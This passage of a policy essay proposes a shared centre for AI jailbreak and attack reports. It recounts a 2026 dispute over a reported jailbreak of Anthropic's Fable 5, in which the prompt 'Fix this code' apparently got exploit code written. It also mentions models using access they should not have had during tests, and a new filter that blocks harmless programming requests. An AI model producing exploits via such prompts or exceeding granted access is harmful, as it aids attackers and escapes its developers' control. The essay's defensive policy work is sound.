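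Several think tanks have made similar proposals. Hersman cites one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". But secret intelligence is hard to use, because many of the engineers who build safeguards are foreign nationals and few are likely to have security clearances. CISA gave up sharing classified indicators because of the cost. A fusion centre would therefore be a useful supplement for a few grave threats, but poorly suited to sharing a list of fraudulent accounts.

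The newest candidate is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, announced on 4 August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the draft principles, which include confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to anyone affected, and independent governance that no single vendor can control. SAFE would treat open and proprietary systems alike and could publish reusable tests and detection rules.

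SAFE suits incidents like the ones that summer, when models broke into real companies during tests. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out to Muncaster that there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it should not have had. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because a model that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. But SAFE is still a proposal, and a group of 120 is far too large for sharing working jailbreaks.

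The government opened one sharing body in 2026, but it handles reports of flaws in ordinary software, many of which AI models now find. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up this clearinghouse, and the White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle. Axios expected it to sort jailbreak reports as well (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026), but the order does not mention them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body without government oversight, but there is no public sign that it will exchange attack reports.

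### How a jailbreak report shut down two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners who use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The dates and times below (in US Eastern Time) come from Anthropic, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

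| Date in June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| 9–11 | Amazon's researchers find a jailbreak in Fable, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it on a White House call about something else, then tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 11–12 | Amazon gives officials its report; at least five other companies also call officials |
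| 12, morning | By an official's account, the administration spends hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 12, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an order barring all foreign nationals from using them |
| 12, about 10 pm | Anthropic, which can't check its users' nationality, has cut off everyone |
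| 26 | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos again |
| 30 | The government lifts the controls, and Fable returns the next day |

Amazon may have been testing Fable on its own initiative, but Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's views. The names of the other five companies and what they told officials are not public. Herrera and Nolan's sources close to Amazon say that Jassy was worried about the hacking capabilities of all frontier models.

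The next day David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

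Anthropic says officials gave it only spoken evidence and an order without details. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic later tested the second claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

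Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government. She agreed that the researchers had asked ordinary defensive questions. She said the dangerous prompt amounted to three words, "Fix this code" (Fortune, 2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions.

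The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. The government has published nothing to show that this jailbreak unlocked anything special. But officials had some reason to worry, because Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and now one of its largest investors was reporting a way around them. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The administration says the company turned down a request to fix or withdraw the model, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave no sign before the ultimatum that it saw Fable as a national security threat.

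Anthropic eventually changed the product. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

### Who will report the next one?

Anthropic could not have protected itself by keeping quiet, because the report came from another company. The lesson for other developers is still discouraging. A developer that tells five rivals about a jailbreak in its own model now knows that any of them could ring the Treasury. In the earlier worked example, sending a report cost 3 and receiving one was worth 10. Suppose that each report also carries a 1% chance of a shutdown that would cost the sender 1,000. The average cost of sending a report then rises from 3 to 13, which is more than receiving one is worth, so developers stop sharing.

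The risk extends beyond companies already on bad terms with the administration, as Anthropic was after a dispute with the Pentagon. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Outside experts may also become less willing to grade jailbreaks for a centre. After Moussouris gave her opinion, the administration described her as a "radical Democrat", Axios reported.

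On the other hand, if officials are going to hear about a jailbreak anyway, a developer is arguably better off telling them first, with a grade and a plan for fixing it. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to join the clearinghouse. But it made these promises while it was trying to get its models back, so they are weak evidence of what other developers would volunteer.

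The government needs a way to act. If a jailbreak let thousands of people attack power grids, a voluntary centre could warn its members but could not make the developer withdraw the model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. No such law applied in June. The frontier-model section of the executive order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department used export controls instead. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that this left the department on "very shaky legal ground".

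Officials should give the developer the report in writing and have CAISI try the same prompts on other companies' models before anyone issues an order. This need not take long, since Anthropic had made a first comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the evening of 12 June. An AI centre could make the testing faster. If Amazon had sent its prompts to the other members on 11 June, each could have tried them overnight, and officials might have known by morning that the problem was not specific to Fable.

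The centre would also need a rule, agreed in advance, about which reports go to the government. NASA similarly passes on reports of crimes and accidents but keeps the rest from the FAA. An AI centre could send CAISI every jailbreak report above a certain severity grade, along with the developer's reply, and no others. Members would still be free to go to the authorities about a serious danger, because a contract that stopped them would be indefensible. But the contract could require them to tell the affected developer first, as Amazon apparently did, and to include the developer's reply.

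A government-run centre is therefore a poor choice for everyday reports. The government can order a model off the market, so developers will be careful about what they tell it, just as pilots were with the FAA. A member-run body with a narrow, written link to CAISI seems more likely to receive candid reports. The Forum's agreement is the obvious starting point, as long as people who don't work for Forum members get a real say in running the centre.

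### Reach and trust

Admitting more companies lets a centre warn more of them, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking the centre's reports. With six members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 6%. With 30 it is 26%, and with 155, the size of the Aviation ISAC, it is 79%. A leaked list of attackers' network addresses does little harm, but a leaked collection of working jailbreaks could do a great deal.

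Anthropic has already faced this trade-off with Glasswing, its programme for defenders. Each addition gave more defenders a useful tool, but one disputed name cast doubt on the whole list. The programme began with 12 partners and added about 40 American software companies. The government then approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later added about 50 to it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, but the affair damaged trust between Anthropic and the security agencies, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such links.

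There is a strong case for admitting SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. It makes a frontier model, which distillers have used alongside the models of Forum members. But when a researcher reported a serious jailbreak in 2025, xAI sent only an automated reply, so the centre should ask the company to name people who will answer reports before admitting it.

Start-ups have less to contribute, but attackers use them to get access to larger companies' models. The criminals who went after roughly thirty AI companies in four days were looking for keys to those models. A start-up needs to hear about such an attack within hours, but it does not need to see anyone's jailbreaks to stop the attack.

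The centre should admit companies that release open weights, because attackers can move to their models when the closed ones improve. These companies could use reports to improve their next model, but a jailbreak of the current one stays dangerous for as long as people run downloaded copies, so the centre should restrict reports of such jailbreaks permanently. Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

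Cloud hosts can see suspicious accounts that developers can't. The largest hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop their own models, and Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. A report sent to such a company could interest its sales staff and investment managers as well as its security team. The centre should send reports only to named security staff and require the company to record who else sees them.

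Outside researchers find many jailbreaks but often have no way to report them. Gleave and Barton-Cooper complain that most existing channels require overly broad promises of secrecy. An AI centre could be the independent go-between they propose. It would not need to admit researchers as members, since they can send in reports without reading everyone else's. After the June dispute, Anthropic opened its own channel on the bug-bounty site HackerOne for jailbreaks of Fable, but a researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models would still have to contact all four.

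Foreign companies are the hardest group to decide whether to admit. A European developer faces the same attackers as an American one, so excluding it would leave a gap in the centre's coverage. But American export rules may limit what it can receive, as Glasswing's foreign partners discovered in June.

Admitting the Chinese developers accused of distillation would defeat much of the centre's purpose, because a distiller that read a report on its own campaign would learn which accounts to abandon. But a terrorist who wants help with a nerve agent can use a Chinese model as easily as an American one, so everyone benefits if DeepSeek or Moonshot fixes a jailbreak that provides such help. The centre could privately warn such a company about a specific danger without making it a member. It should base exclusion on evidence of attacks on members, not on nationality alone, and let a company apply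 again once the attacks have stopped.

Tiered membership, as in the scheme below, would let the centre control what each of these groups sees. The Aviation ISAC also seems to have tiers, though they may determine only what members pay.

| Tier | Who belongs | What they receive | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Frontier developers | Full reports, with test prompts on request | Contribute, and keep trained testers available |
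| Network | Start-ups, cloud hosts, smaller open-weight developers, vetted foreign companies | Indicators, attacks on shared tools, and jailbreaks known to work on their own models | Name a contact who can act at any hour, and report matches |
| Reporters | Outside researchers | A grade for each jailbreak they send, and news of the fix | Keep the prompts confidential until the embargo ends |
| Public | Everyone else | General accounts after a fix | Nothing |

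The tiers slow sharing somewhat, because someone has to decide which tier each report belongs in. The largest companies could also use them to keep the best information for themselves. Written criteria for promotion would help prevent this. For example, a start-up could apply to join the core after sending useful reports for a year and passing a security check.

### Money, staff and expulsion

An AI centre has to answer reports at night, so it needs an analyst on duty around the clock. Covering those 168 hours a week takes five or six full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $300,000 each, six would cost $1.8 million a year, which is more than half of the Forum's 2025 revenue but a trivial amount for its members.

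The core members could pay nearly all of the budget and charge the network tier little or nothing, since a start-up that stays away because of the fee weakens everyone's defences. No company should pay more than perhaps a fifth, or the centre might hesitate to offend it. Government funding is also risky. The MS-ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging members. The non-profit that runs it has since started a cyber-defence pilot with OpenAI (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*). Such help may be very useful, but a centre that depends on a developer could find it awkward to report on that developer's failures.

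The centre should employ its analysts directly. An engineer on loan from one AI developer would spend a year reading about the weaknesses of the other five, then return to a company that competes with them. Staff on loan from members do understand the technology, and the Aviation ISAC has had a director on secondment from GE. If the centre can't find enough specialists any other way, it could keep borrowed staff away from the full jailbreak reports and bar them from safeguard work for some months after they return.

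A small panel of people who work for none of the members should decide whether to expel a company. If the members voted, they might remove a competitor because it was winning customers, and a company that lost access to warnings could claim that its rivals had organised a boycott. The panel should act only on grounds listed in the contract, including leaking a report, using one to build a better product, and attacking another member's models.

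The centre's director would still need the power to suspend access immediately, since a member suspected of distilling a rival should not receive reports on distillation while the panel deliberates. A company that takes reports but never sends any could drop to a lower tier instead. Admitting to an embarrassing failure should never be grounds for removal. A company that leaves would have to delete the reports it holds, though its staff could still remember what they had read.

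The centre could publish its rules, members, funding and admission criteria without helping an attacker. Each year it could publish the number of reports of each kind, the share of members that sent any, the typical time before a warning went out, how many reports led to a fix, and how many went to the government. It should also count the honest customers who lost their accounts because of a mistaken report, since nobody inside the centre represents them.

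Published figures can't rule out a cartel, because companies fixing prices would not disclose it in an annual report. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders already lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate, and a private group of those developers would be even harder to judge. An independent auditor would need access to the attack reports that members share. It could check a random sample of them, and the minutes of meetings, for mentions of prices, release dates and product plans.

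The auditor could also check what members did afterwards. If all six developers cut off the same cheap reseller within an hour and none had a record of investigating it, the auditor should ask whether they had agreed to do so. It should report to the independent members of the board, publish its opinion, and be free to take evidence of collusion to the antitrust authorities.
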